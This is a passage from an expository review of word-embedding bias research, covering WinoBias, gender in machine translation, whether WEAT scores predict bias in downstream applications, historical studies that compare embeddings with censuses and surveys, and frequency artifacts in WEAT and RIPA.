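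Biographies and coreference probably gave opposite results because the two programs use the vectors differently. In a WinoBias sentence, the system has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations. Hard debiasing makes each occupation equally similar to "he" and "she", which removes the shortcut that the test is designed to detect. The occupation classifier can still learn its own links between pronouns and occupations from the labelled biographies, because hard debiasing leaves the pronouns fully visible.

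WinoBias sentences are also deliberately difficult. With names replaced, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9 when Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text. The system seems to rely on gender mostly when it has little other information. They also warn that a system can pass WinoBias and still be biased in other ways.

### Translating "friend" into Spanish

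Translating "friend" from English into Spanish requires choosing between "amiga" (female) and "amigo" (male). In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) used this choice to test debiased vectors. All their test sentences follow the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a refrigeration mechanic", with "him", "Mary" or "John" in place of "her" and many other occupations in place of "refrigeration mechanic".

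They trained translation systems on 16.6 million sentence pairs and gave each system one of three sets of word vectors trained on the same texts: original GloVe, hard-debiased GloVe, or GN-GloVe. They put the vectors in the encoder (which reads the English), the decoder (which writes the Spanish), or both. Every system almost always translated "friend" as "amigo" for "him" and "John", so the systems differed on the sentences with "her" and "Mary". Each cell gives the percentage of correct translations ("amiga") for "her", then for "Mary".

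| Vectors | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 2.6 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 4.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 100.0 / 99.5 | 12.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 100.0 / 7.7 | 97.2 / 51.8 | 99.6 / 56.4 |

A system that learned its own vectors scored 99.8% for "her" and 69.5% for "Mary". Escudé Font and Costa-jussà emphasise the systems with vectors in both the encoder and the decoder, where hard debiasing raised the score for "Mary" from 90% to 100%. But the results depend far more on where the vectors are used. Hard debiasing raised the score for "her" from 2.6% to 100% in the encoder but lowered it from 95% to 12% in the decoder, and no theory of gender bias predicts both changes.

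Two features of the experiment may explain these swings. First, the systems kept adjusting the debiased vectors during training, so they could relearn the associations that debiasing had removed. Second, the sentences differ only in the occupation, so a system that translates "my friend" the same way throughout will score close to 0% or 100%. In that case, hundreds of sentences may provide little more evidence than one.

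A system could also get "friend" right and the occupation wrong. For the refrigeration mechanic, only the system with GN-GloVe on both sides produced the feminine "mecánica". BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, compares a translation with a human one, and it barely reflected these errors. The system that wrote "amiga" for "her" only 2.6% of the time scored 30.21, slightly higher than the 29.78 of the system without pre-trained vectors.

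### Does a lower WEAT score predict a fairer application?

These three experiments each compared a few sets of vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wanted to know whether an embedding's WEAT score predicts how unfairly an application will behave across a wide range of bias. They write that the WEAT was first used to show that word vectors reproduce IAT results, and that other researchers later repurposed it as a predictor of bias "via a somewhat muddy logical journey".

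They trained embeddings with two algorithms, skip-gram and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the sequences of letters in the word. Then they made the embeddings less biased and also more biased, in two ways:

- Dataset balancing changes the corpus before training. To reduce bias, they deleted some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper", and to increase it, some like "He was a talented housekeeper". They never deleted more than 5% of the text.
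- Attract-Repel changes the finished vectors. To reduce bias, it pushes "she" away from "housekeeper" and pulls it towards "analyst". To increase bias, it does the reverse.

They did not test hard debiasing because they needed methods that could move bias in both directions, and hard debiasing is designed only to remove it. Their results therefore concern the WEAT as a predictor and don't settle how well the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues works.

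"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" put each embedding into a neural network and kept the vectors fixed during training. The tasks were English coreference, tested with WinoBias, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. After training hundreds of models, the researchers compared the embeddings' WEAT effect sizes with the models' gaps in precision and recall. The correlations ranged from moderately positive to moderately negative.

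| Task and type of bias | Relation between WEAT and the application's gap |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate positive with skip-gram, for precision and recall; none with fastText |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None for precision; for recall, moderate positive after Attract-Repel and moderate negative after dataset balancing |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | Never positive; moderate negative for precision with fastText |
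| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | Positive only for recall with fastText after dataset balancing; negative for precision with skip-gram |

A negative correlation means the application became less fair as the WEAT score improved. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect the positive result for migrants is noise, because they had fewer data points for Spanish. They also found that the training algorithm alone can reverse a bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision on English hate speech was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, but with unmodified skip-gram vectors it was 4 points lower.

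The Spanish tests needed new word lists. An earlier translation of the WEAT had kept names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish-speaking countries and sounds upper-class there. Most of its words for science and art, such as "ciencia" and "escultura", were grammatically feminine. Because words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, the translated test would have measured grammar along with stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with words that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

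They advise developers to measure bias in the application itself. Searching instead for a combination of word lists, algorithm and task in which the WEAT happens to predict that bias could take just as much work.

### The same words in both metrics

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that two metrics need not agree when they measure different stereotypes, even if both work perfectly. One of the WEATs in the earlier study tests whether mathematics is closer to male words and the arts to female ones, while WinoBias tests whether a system links doctors with men and secretaries with women.

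Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered their coreference test, which used WinoBias, as closely matched to the WEAT as possible because both use career words. But the WEAT's career list contains words such as "salary", "office" and "corporation", while WinoBias uses occupations such as "carpenter" and "nurse".

Katô and Miyao took the words for the WEAT from the application's test data. For coreference, they used the male- and female-dominated occupations in WinoBias as targets, and "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attributes. For hate speech, they used PMI and then their own judgement to pick words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group. They generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias, more than twice as many as in the earlier study, and calculated rank correlations between WEAT scores and the gaps in precision, recall and F1.

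| Application | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with its original words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

This is a strong reply for coreference. The WEAT's formula can predict an application's behaviour very well with both fastText and skip-gram. That undermines Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' suggestion that fastText is less predictable because its words share letter sequences. Katô and Miyao also did not reproduce the moderate positive correlation that the earlier study found for skip-gram with the original word lists.

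However, Katô and Miyao changed both the words they used to measure bias and the words they used to increase or reduce it. In the matched condition, they used the WinoBias words and similar ones for both purposes. For example, they moved "secretary" towards or away from "she", then checked whether both the WEAT result and the coreference system's behaviour changed. In the other condition, they altered the embeddings using the WEAT's own words, such as those for mathematics and the arts. The high correlations may partly reflect which words they moved, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of measuring the right words.

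The matched words also come from the test whose results the WEAT is supposed to predict. A developer who already has WinoBias can run it instead of the WEAT. Someone who releases an embedding for general use doesn't know which words will matter in each application.

For hate speech, matching the words barely helped. Katô and Miyao expected that if an embedding links words typical of African-American English with hatefulness, the program would flag more tweets containing them. It would then make more false accusations, lowering precision for these tweets, but miss less real hate speech, raising recall. The WEAT should therefore correlate positively with the precision gap between White-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets and negatively with the recall gap. For gender, where their lists paired male words with hateful ones, they expected the opposite signs. All eight correlations for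 precision and recall have the expected sign, which hints at a real effect, but only one is statistically significant, and all are too weak to be useful. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech, so similarities between individual words reveal little about the program's decisions.

Even where the correlation is high, a good WEAT score doesn't mean the application is fair. At a WEAT score of zero, Katô and Miyao still found a gap of around 10 points in F1 between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences. They warn that using the WEAT instead of WinoBias could lead people to underestimate bias. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar gap of 7.9 points with hard-debiased vectors, and it nearly disappeared when they added the gender-swapped texts. This suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from the application's own training data.

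Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using the WEAT to measure a model's bias, but they consider it a good descriptive measure for social scientists and for studying bias in human texts. Their experiments did not test this descriptive use. Testing it would require comparing WEAT scores with evidence about people instead of the error rates of programs.

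## What has bias in corpora been used to show about society, and do surveys and censuses agree?

Researchers have tested embeddings as descriptions of society by comparing their bias scores with censuses, opinion surveys and Implicit Association Test (IAT) results. The scores agree well with people's beliefs about the gender of occupations, and somewhat less well with who holds those jobs. For race, the agreement is weaker and varies widely between embeddings.

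### From a corpus to a claim about society

An upstream study usually follows five steps:

1. Choose corpora that differ in period, place, author or audience.
2. Train a separate embedding on each corpus, with the same algorithm and settings.
3. Choose seed words, and compute the same score for the same words in every embedding.
4. Compare the scores between embeddings.
5. Check the scores against evidence from outside the texts.

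In *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years*, for example, researchers collected the articles published from 1998 to 2019 that were available online from the *Daily Nation*, a Kenyan newspaper. They left out articles by international news agencies, grouped the rest into three-year periods and trained a GloVe embedding on each. As a check, they also trained embeddings on single years and repeated the work with word2vec.

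Corpora can also differ by place. In the preprint of *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) compared American and British texts from around 1900. Other studies concentrate on one kind of text, and in *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, Matsui and Ferrara (2022) list examples about judges, central banks and job openings. They point out that researchers doing such studies want a model that overfits, meaning it learns the peculiarities of one collection, which computer scientists usually try to prevent.

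Researchers can't directly compare a word's vectors from two different embeddings. Each training run starts from random numbers, so the twentieth entry for "nurse" in a 1950s embedding doesn't correspond to the twentieth entry in a 1990s one. Researchers instead compare distances between words within each embedding, which don't depend on the direction of its axes. Matsui and Ferrara call a score of this kind a "working variable", a stand-in for the concept the researcher wants to study. The fifth step is to check whether it is a good stand-in.

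Old texts are also hard to digitize accurately. In *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, Borenstein (2024) describes how software that converts scanned pages into text misreads damaged paper, complex layouts and difficult typefaces. Borenstein also warns against correcting everything that looks irregular, because unusual spelling and dialect may be part of what a historian wants to study.

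### A century of American text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to the twentieth century in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. They wrote that they aimed to use the bias to study historical change, "not to debias". They used nine existing embeddings based on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, and the Google News embedding for the present.

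Their score compares distances. For a list M of neutral words, such as occupations, it is

Σ_{w in M} ( ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖ )

Here m is the average vector of male words such as "he" and "him", and f is the average vector of their female counterparts. If "librarian" lies 1.20 from m and 1.15 from f (invented figures), it contributes 0.05. A positive total means the list leans female. Using cosine similarity instead gives nearly the same results, with correlations above 0.95 in most cases.

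For ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues replaced the gendered words with 20 common surnames for each group. They had to leave out Black Americans because Black and white Americans largely share the same most common surnames. They also dropped "Smith" from the census comparison because it is both an occupation and a surname.

They then compared the scores with several kinds of outside evidence. They report r², the share of the variation for which a straight line accounts, and its square root is the correlation. (*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a later review, quotes one of these r² values as a correlation, which makes the agreement look weaker than it is.)

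| Outside evidence | Embedding | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 | Google News | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Women's share of occupations, all decades together | Historical | 0.236 | 0.49 |
| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | Google News | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | Google News | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Ratings of 230 adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | Historical | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |
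| Stereotypes of Chinese people among Princeton students, 1933 to 1969 | Historical | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| Change in those stereotypes, 1933 to 1969 | Historical | 0.472 | 0.69 |

The correlation of 0.71 with women's share of occupations is lower than the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found with other vectors and other occupations. The correlation is weaker still in the historical embeddings. Garg and colleagues argue that a given score stands for about the same percentage of women in any decade, because adding a separate term for each decade raises r² only from 0.236 to 0.298. This supports comparing scores across time. But the percentage of women leaves about three quarters of the variation in scores unexplained, so no one could use the 1930s score for "librarian" to estimate how many librarians were women.

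Averages over many occupations follow the census more closely. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved steadily towards neutral while women's share of the same occupations rose. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise for four decades will appear to move together.

It is harder to predict which words will change and by how much. The Princeton surveys allow such a test because, in both 1933 and 1969, students chose the adjectives that they thought described Chinese people. Adjectives that gained or lost support tended to move in the same direction in the embeddings. The correlation of 0.69 is high, but it comes from at most 15 adjectives and from undergraduates at one university.

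The most informative comparison is between women's actual share of each occupation and people's stereotypes about it. For the occupations with both kinds of data, the stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers account for 65.5% of the variation in the Google News scores, and women's actual share accounts for 45.2%. Garg and colleagues then used census data to predict both the ratings and the scores, and the errors in the two predictions have a correlation of 0.81. Where people think of an occupation as more female than its workforce is, the embedding usually errs in the same direction. This is strong evidence that the vectors contain shared stereotypes as well as employment patterns, at least for gender and recent news, but the test can't be repeated for 1920 because no one collected such ratings then.

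### Dating a change in attitudes

To find out when the portrayal of women changed, Garg and colleagues scored a large list of adjectives in each decade and correlated the scores for every pair of decades. The decades fell into two blocks, split between the 1960s and the 1970s. The scores changed more between those two decades than between any other neighbouring pair, and the researchers connect this shift with the women's movement.

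The adjectives that leaned most towards women also changed. They included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved towards women after 1960, but only by 0.005 per decade. Garg and colleagues calculate that these words would become neutral shortly after 2020 if the four-decade trend continued in a straight line. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change.

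They warn against reading much into single words. "Hysterical" was among the five most female-leaning adjectives in 1920 and outside the top 100 by 1990, which fits its history as a diagnosis that doctors gave women. Yet in the Google News vectors it leans more female than "emotional" does.

For Asian surnames, the same method showed two abrupt changes in associations. Garg and colleagues link the first, between the 1950s and the 1960s, to the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 and the immigration that followed. The second came between the 1970s and the 1980s, when a second generation was growing up. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive" in 1990. As a kind of control, Garg and colleagues point to Hispanic surnames, whose associations changed gradually, which fits a history in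 which no single event dominated.

These dates are less precise than the explanations attached to them. An embedding trained on a whole decade of text can't show the year a change began, and much of the text from the 1960s predates the 1965 Act. Many other things happened in the same years, and researchers can nearly always find an event to match a break in a graph of American history. Garg and colleagues call the work exploratory and don't claim to have identified causes.

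### The meanings of class

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in the published version of *The Geometry of Culture*, asked how ideas that belong to social class relate to one another. They trained ten embeddings, one for each decade of the twentieth century, on text from millions of books in the Google Ngrams corpus. They then built a direction for each idea, such as affluence, education or cultivated taste, from a set P of opposites like "rich" and "poor":

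direction = (1/|P|) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The opposites came from five thesauri. Two were more than a century old, to cover words about wealth, such as "penurious", that appear only in the early decades. The cosine between two directions measures how closely two ideas are associated. For wealth and education, a cosine near 1 means that words associated with being rich also tend to be associated with being educated, while a cosine near 0 means there is little relationship between the two associations.

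Most of these relations hardly changed in a hundred years. The exception was education, whose link with affluence was weak at the start of the century but stronger by the end than that of any other idea compared with affluence.

Kozlowski and colleagues considered whether words associated with education were also associated with affluence only because they were associated with cultivation. They used a regression to compare words with the same position on the cultivation direction. Among such words, those more strongly associated with education were slightly less associated with affluence in the first half of the twentieth century, but clearly more associated with it by the 1990s. The researchers conclude that education had become a sign of wealth in its own right.

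Affluence was also slightly associated with femininity, although men earned more and controlled more wealth. In the first decade of the century, the nouns most associated with affluence included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", which were also strongly associated with women. Kozlowski and colleagues cite the sociologist Thorstein Veblen, who in 1899 described how rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters. So the embedding may be a good guide to what people associated with wealth, but anyone who used it to infer who held the wealth would wrongly conclude that women did.

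To check the method, they asked people to rate 59 words for class, gender and race, then correlated the average ratings with the words' positions in three embeddings.

| Embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams, 2000 to 2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web text (GloVe) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The historical analysis leaves out race because the result for race was poor. One likely reason for the poor result is that a direction from "black" to "white" also picks up words about colour.

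They also found a 1958 survey in which Americans rated 349 words on 20 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. The 1950s embedding agreed with the ratings on every scale, with correlations above 0.60 on six of them. This is rare direct evidence that an embedding of old books can recover what people of the time thought. But the survey covers only one decade, so it can't confirm the finding about education, which is about change over a century.

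### Which beliefs embeddings recover

Those surveys covered many kinds of words. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) focused on beliefs about kinds of people. Joseph and Morgan asked 247 Americans about 57 identities, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug". Respondents rated how good, powerful, active and old such people are, and how likely they are to be female. They also estimated the percentage who are Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Middle Eastern, and said how strongly each identity made them think of institutions such as medicine or the family. Joseph and Morgan added three older surveys and compared all four with 12 public embeddings, using several seed lists and scoring formulas.

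Across all these combinations, the average correlation between embedding and survey was 0.32. The choice of formula made little difference. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, and no embedding was best for everything. Seed words mattered little except for gender, where using the survey's own wording instead of "he" and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

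The embeddings' accuracy depended most on which belief was being measured. They did well on gender and on links with institutions, and poorly on race and age. The best predictor of accuracy was how much the average ratings differed between identities, with a correlation of 0.91.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose that a word's score equals its survey rating plus random error. If V is the variance of the ratings and E the variance of the error, the correlation between scores and ratings is

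√( V / (V + E) )

The correlation is 0.89 when V is four times E but 0.45 when V is a quarter of E, even though the typical error for each word is the same. A low correlation for race may therefore mean that few of the 57 identities differ much by race, not that texts contain few racial stereotypes. Joseph and Morgan say that a list of strongly racialised identities with no particular gender might well reverse the result.

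They also tested single beliefs. For the age of a "boy", for instance, they took every identity that respondents had clearly placed as older or younger, and counted how often the embedding placed it the same way. On average, the two matched in 74.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is optimistic because they used the survey itself to pick the best method for each kind of belief, which a historian without a survey can't do.

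The embedding was almost perfectly accurate for the most extreme beliefs. Respondents guessed that 47.3% of criminals and 42.4% of thugs are Black, the two highest figures for any identity, and the embedding ranked both correctly. It was much less accurate on how likely respondents thought a "liberal" was to be Black, and Joseph and Morgan couldn't explain why.

They suggest that researchers who study culture may be safest looking only at extreme results, but many historical claims rest on weaker ones. For example, competence words drifted towards women after 1960, but the shift was small and the words don't lean strongly towards either gender. Embeddings are least reliable in such cases.

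### Across languages, and in books for children

Comparing languages can test whether groups whose texts are more biased are also more biased themselves. Caliskan and Lewis describe a study in which Lewis and Lupyan (2020) applied the WEAT for career and family to embeddings of 25 languages. Native speakers translated the words. Because "John" and "Amy" have no real translations, Lewis and Lupyan replaced them with words such as "man" and "woman". In languages with grammatical gender, they compared masculine forms only with male words and feminine forms only with female ones, so that they would not mistake grammatical gender for stereotype.

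In 22 of the 25 languages, words for men were closer to words for careers, and words for women were closer to words for family. Lewis and Lupyan then calculated the average IAT result of each language's speakers from more than 650,000 tests. Speakers of languages with more biased texts tended to show a stronger bias on the IAT, and the correlation was moderate. The bias in the texts also correlated with women's share of graduates in science and engineering.

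This is better evidence than the original WEAT results, which showed only that English texts and English speakers have similar biases. But 25 languages are a small sample, and related languages and neighbouring cultures are not independent cases. A language is also a poor proxy for a society, because all Spanish speakers share one text score whether they live in Mexico or Spain. Like the English results, the correlation does not show whether texts shape people's biases or the other way round.

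A larger study, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, makes the results harder to interpret. It used embeddings from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 collections of web text. If the finding in its title is right, a high score does not simply indicate a poor or traditional society.

Researchers have also compared texts by audience. According to Caliskan and Lewis, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained embeddings on popular books for children under six. The books linked males with careers and mathematics, and females with family, language and art, more strongly than a similar amount of adult fiction did. Charlesworth and colleagues (2020) studied children's books, speech to and by children, films and television. They found the same kinds of bias in all of them, and the bias was about equally strong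 in language for children and for adults. Both studies support the claim that children meet gender stereotypes in language, but they disagree on whether the stereotypes are stronger in language for children than in language for adults.

### A stereotype that the records contradict

In most of these studies, stereotype and reality agree, so a researcher can't easily tell which one the text reflects. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose a case where they differ. Women in the American workforce are about as old as men. In 2023, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the median age of its workers was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

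The researchers placed 3,495 terms for occupations and social roles, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on one line from female to male and another from young to old. In the language model GPT-2 Large, the two positions had a correlation of 0.87, meaning that roles closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end. The researchers found the same pattern in eight other models, including the static embeddings word2vec and GloVe.

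The figures 0.87 and −0.05 don't measure quite the same thing. For static embeddings, the words at the young end of the line were "child", "teenager" and "adolescent". A word such as "nanny" would lie close to "child" because nannies look after children, whatever their own age. If texts often mention women together with children, female roles could score as young even though no writer thinks of the women as young. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the test with longer word lists and found the same result, but these lists also contained "child", "baby" and "infant".

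Photographs don't have this problem, and they support the main claim. In 451,562 images of celebrities from the film database IMDb, with ages calculated from dates of birth, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men, though film studios may really hire younger women. For ordinary occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues asked people to judge the ages of faces in Google image results, then compared those judgments with census data by industry. In production and services, working women were older than working men in every year they checked, but the men looked older in the images.

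They also ran an experiment with 459 Americans to test whether such images affect beliefs. Some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations, while a control group searched for pictures of things like apples and guitars. Participants who chose a picture of a woman for an occupation then guessed that people in it were 1.75 years younger, on average, than the control group guessed. Those who chose a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older. Participants picked the pictures themselves, so some of the difference may come from what they already believed. The experiment is still stronger evidence that media influence people than the correlations between languages are.

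### What authors write, believe and leave out

*Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* grounds the inference from text to belief in a family of theories in which people learn a culture by encountering patterns of association and generalising from them. If so, an embedding trained on what people read should pick up some of what they learn. The surveys support this for strong and widely shared beliefs. But writers can use two words in similar contexts for reasons that have little to do with their opinions.

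The simplest reason is grammar. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor". A program that counts words will record a male word beside "doctor", although the sentence doesn't reveal the doctor's sex. Such accidents may cancel out over millions of sentences, but they won't if men are the subject of most of them. This may be one reason occupations with equal numbers of women and men were still associated more with men in every decade that Garg and colleagues studied.

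Authors also write about events. Garg and colleagues found that words for Islam moved closer to words for terrorism in the *New York Times* after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. Reporters who covered those attacks had to use both kinds of word. The change could mean that reporters came to think worse of Muslims, but it could also have occurred without any change in their opinions.

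A text can even mention a prejudice in order to oppose it. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* lists the words nearest to terms for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in the same newspaper. In 1986 the list included "promiscuity" and "bestiality". In 2000 it included "homophobia" and "discrimination", which critics of prejudice use more than others do, and "ordination", probably because churches were arguing about gay clergy. Cosine similarity can show that these subjects came up together, but not which side the writer took.

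Even when a score reflects opinion, it may match one measure of opinion and not another. Many psychologists hold that people see social groups as either warm or competent, but seldom both. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports that Kurdi and colleagues tested this on 20 groups, from professionals to the unemployed. In both the embeddings and the IAT, groups that scored as warmer also scored as more competent. The mismatch with the psychologists' view may reflect a real difference between implicit and stated attitudes. It may also arise because "friendly" and "smart" are both words of praise, and these methods mostly measure whether people speak well of a group.

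Bias measured in a corpus may not reflect everyone's opinions. Kozlowski and colleagues note that published books may not represent the views of marginalised people, who wrote few of them. Garg and colleagues note that they may not represent popular attitudes around 1910 either. A survey from 1958 can show that books matched the views of its respondents, but there is no comparable survey for the start of the twentieth century.

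The hardest problem is that people leave the obvious unsaid, as the phrase "male nurse" shows. Embeddings partly avoid this problem because they draw on all of a word's contexts, but it can still distort comparisons over time. Suppose newspapers in 1950 seldom mentioned women who practised medicine, and called them "woman doctors" when they did. As such women became common, reporters would drop "woman" and write "she" more often. The first change weakens the link between "doctor" and female words, the second strengthens it, and the score shows only the net result. The census suggests that the score usually moves in the right direction for occupations, but there is no census to check it against for a trait such as "logical".

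## Does the measured bias come from the text or from the training method?

An embedding's bias score depends on the corpus, the algorithm that trained the vectors, and the formula that compares them. An engineer deciding whether to correct an embedding can ignore which of these produced the bias, because an application will use the vectors either way. But a historian studying the text needs to know whether the bias came from the corpus. If "logical" scores as male in newspapers from 1950, but the same algorithm would have given it that score in newspapers without any such pattern, the score is not evidence about the newspapers. Agreement with surveys and censuses suggests that the scores contain real information, but it doesn't show how much of a particular score came from the method.

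### Vector length and word frequency

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved two propositions against the WEAT. Both concern the simplest case, in which each attribute list contains a single word, x or y. The first starts from a word w that is unbiased in the sense of their debiasing theorem, so its dot products with x and y are equal. The WEAT's score for this word is

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (1/‖w‖) · ( w · x/‖x‖ − w · y/‖y‖ )

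Unless both dot products are zero, this score is zero only if the vectors for x and y have the same length. Earlier research found that the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. So the WEAT scores w as neutral only if x and y are equally frequent in the corpus.

For example, let w have length 2, x length 3 and y length 4, and let both dot products be 2.4. The cosines are 0.4 and 0.3, so a word with no bias in the corpus has a score of 0.1. The score can also understate bias. If the dot products are 1.8 with x and 2.4 with y, then w is more associated with y in the corpus, but both cosines are 0.3 and the score is zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias, which is a stronger claim than their proof supports.

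The full WEAT also subtracts one target list's average score from the other's. This cancels any error that affects both lists equally, but not one that affects common target words more than rare ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected little trouble with gender because they thought words like "man" and "woman" were about equally frequent in most corpora. But *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports 11.8 million occurrences of "he" in the English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". It also reports that "man" was nearly twice as frequent as "woman".

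### Doors and curtains

The second proposition concerns a WEAT with one target word in each list as well. The standard deviation of two scores is half the gap between them, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. With "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001, and the effect size is still 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared "door" with "curtain":

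| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Conclusion from the WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more male than "curtain" |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more female than "curtain" |

The p-values are zero because Ethayarajh and colleagues counted only divisions with a larger statistic than the real one. Counting the real division too would make the p-values 0.5, so the zeros are less alarming than they look. Caliskan and colleagues used longer lists, so their effect sizes are not automatically at the maximum. The change of direction between the first and last rows, which comes from the choice of attribute words, is harder to dismiss.

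Longer lists have problems of their own. Schröder and colleagues point out that the effect size can be zero even though every target word is biased. If each list contains one word with a score of 0.1 and one with −0.1, the two averages are equal. They also proved that the score of a single word has no fixed scale:

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, a − b) · ‖a − b‖

Here a and b are the averages of the two sets of attribute vectors, with each vector first rescaled to length 1. Suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.2 with the line between the male and female averages in two periods, but the averages are 0.5 apart in the first period and 0.8 apart in the second. The score for "nurse" then rises from 0.10 to 0.16 only because the gendered words moved apart.

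### A score that corresponds to counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction b:

β(w; b) = w · b

The gender direction has length 1, but the word vectors keep their original lengths. If a single pair of words, x and y, defines the direction, and skip-gram has reproduced its table of co-occurrence statistics without error, this equals

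β(w; b) = K · log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ], where K = 1 / √( λ (α − csPMI(x, y)) )

Here p(w|x) is the probability that a word near x is w. The factor K depends only on the embedding's constants λ and α and on csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), so it is the same for every word w.

If "nurse" accounts for 12 of the 400 words near "she" in a corpus and 12 of the 1,200 words near "he", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, and the logarithm of their ratio is log 3 ≈ 1.10. With λ = 1, α = −1 and csPMI = −10, K is 1/3 and the RIPA is about 0.37. The greater frequency of "he" does not affect the ratio.

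Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the choice of word pair hardly matters, provided that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. In the Google News embedding, the difference vectors of the ten standard gender pairs have an average cosine of only 0.5, so they meet this condition loosely at best. RIPA also has no significance test. A ratio of 3 could come from a dozen co-occurrences or from thousands, and there is no way to tell which from the vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same objection to the WEAT's p-values, which are calculated without regard to how often the words occur together.

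### What training adds

Because the formula links vectors to counts, we can use it to compare a corpus directly with an embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and computed each word's RIPA twice, once from its vector and once from the co-occurrence counts. The two would be equal if training reproduced the counts perfectly. The averages in the table ignore whether a word leans female or male.

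| Words | Genderedness in the corpus | Genderedness in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" (164 words) | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" (68 words) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, chosen at random (200 words) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training made the first two groups much more gendered, while neutral words stayed level on average. Individual words could change a great deal, as with "nurse", which leaned female by 0.190 in the corpus and by 1.047 in the embedding. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the corpus (0.063) but male in the embedding (0.162), so a researcher who counted words and one who trained vectors would report opposite findings about that word from the same text.

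The corpus figures depend on estimates of λ and α, but a poor estimate would stretch or shrink all three groups in about the same proportion, so it can't easily explain why only two of them changed. The selection of words is a bigger concern. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with the Google News embedding, so an embedding had already placed them far apart by gender. The neutral words were a random sample. Part of the apparent amplification may come from this difference in selection.

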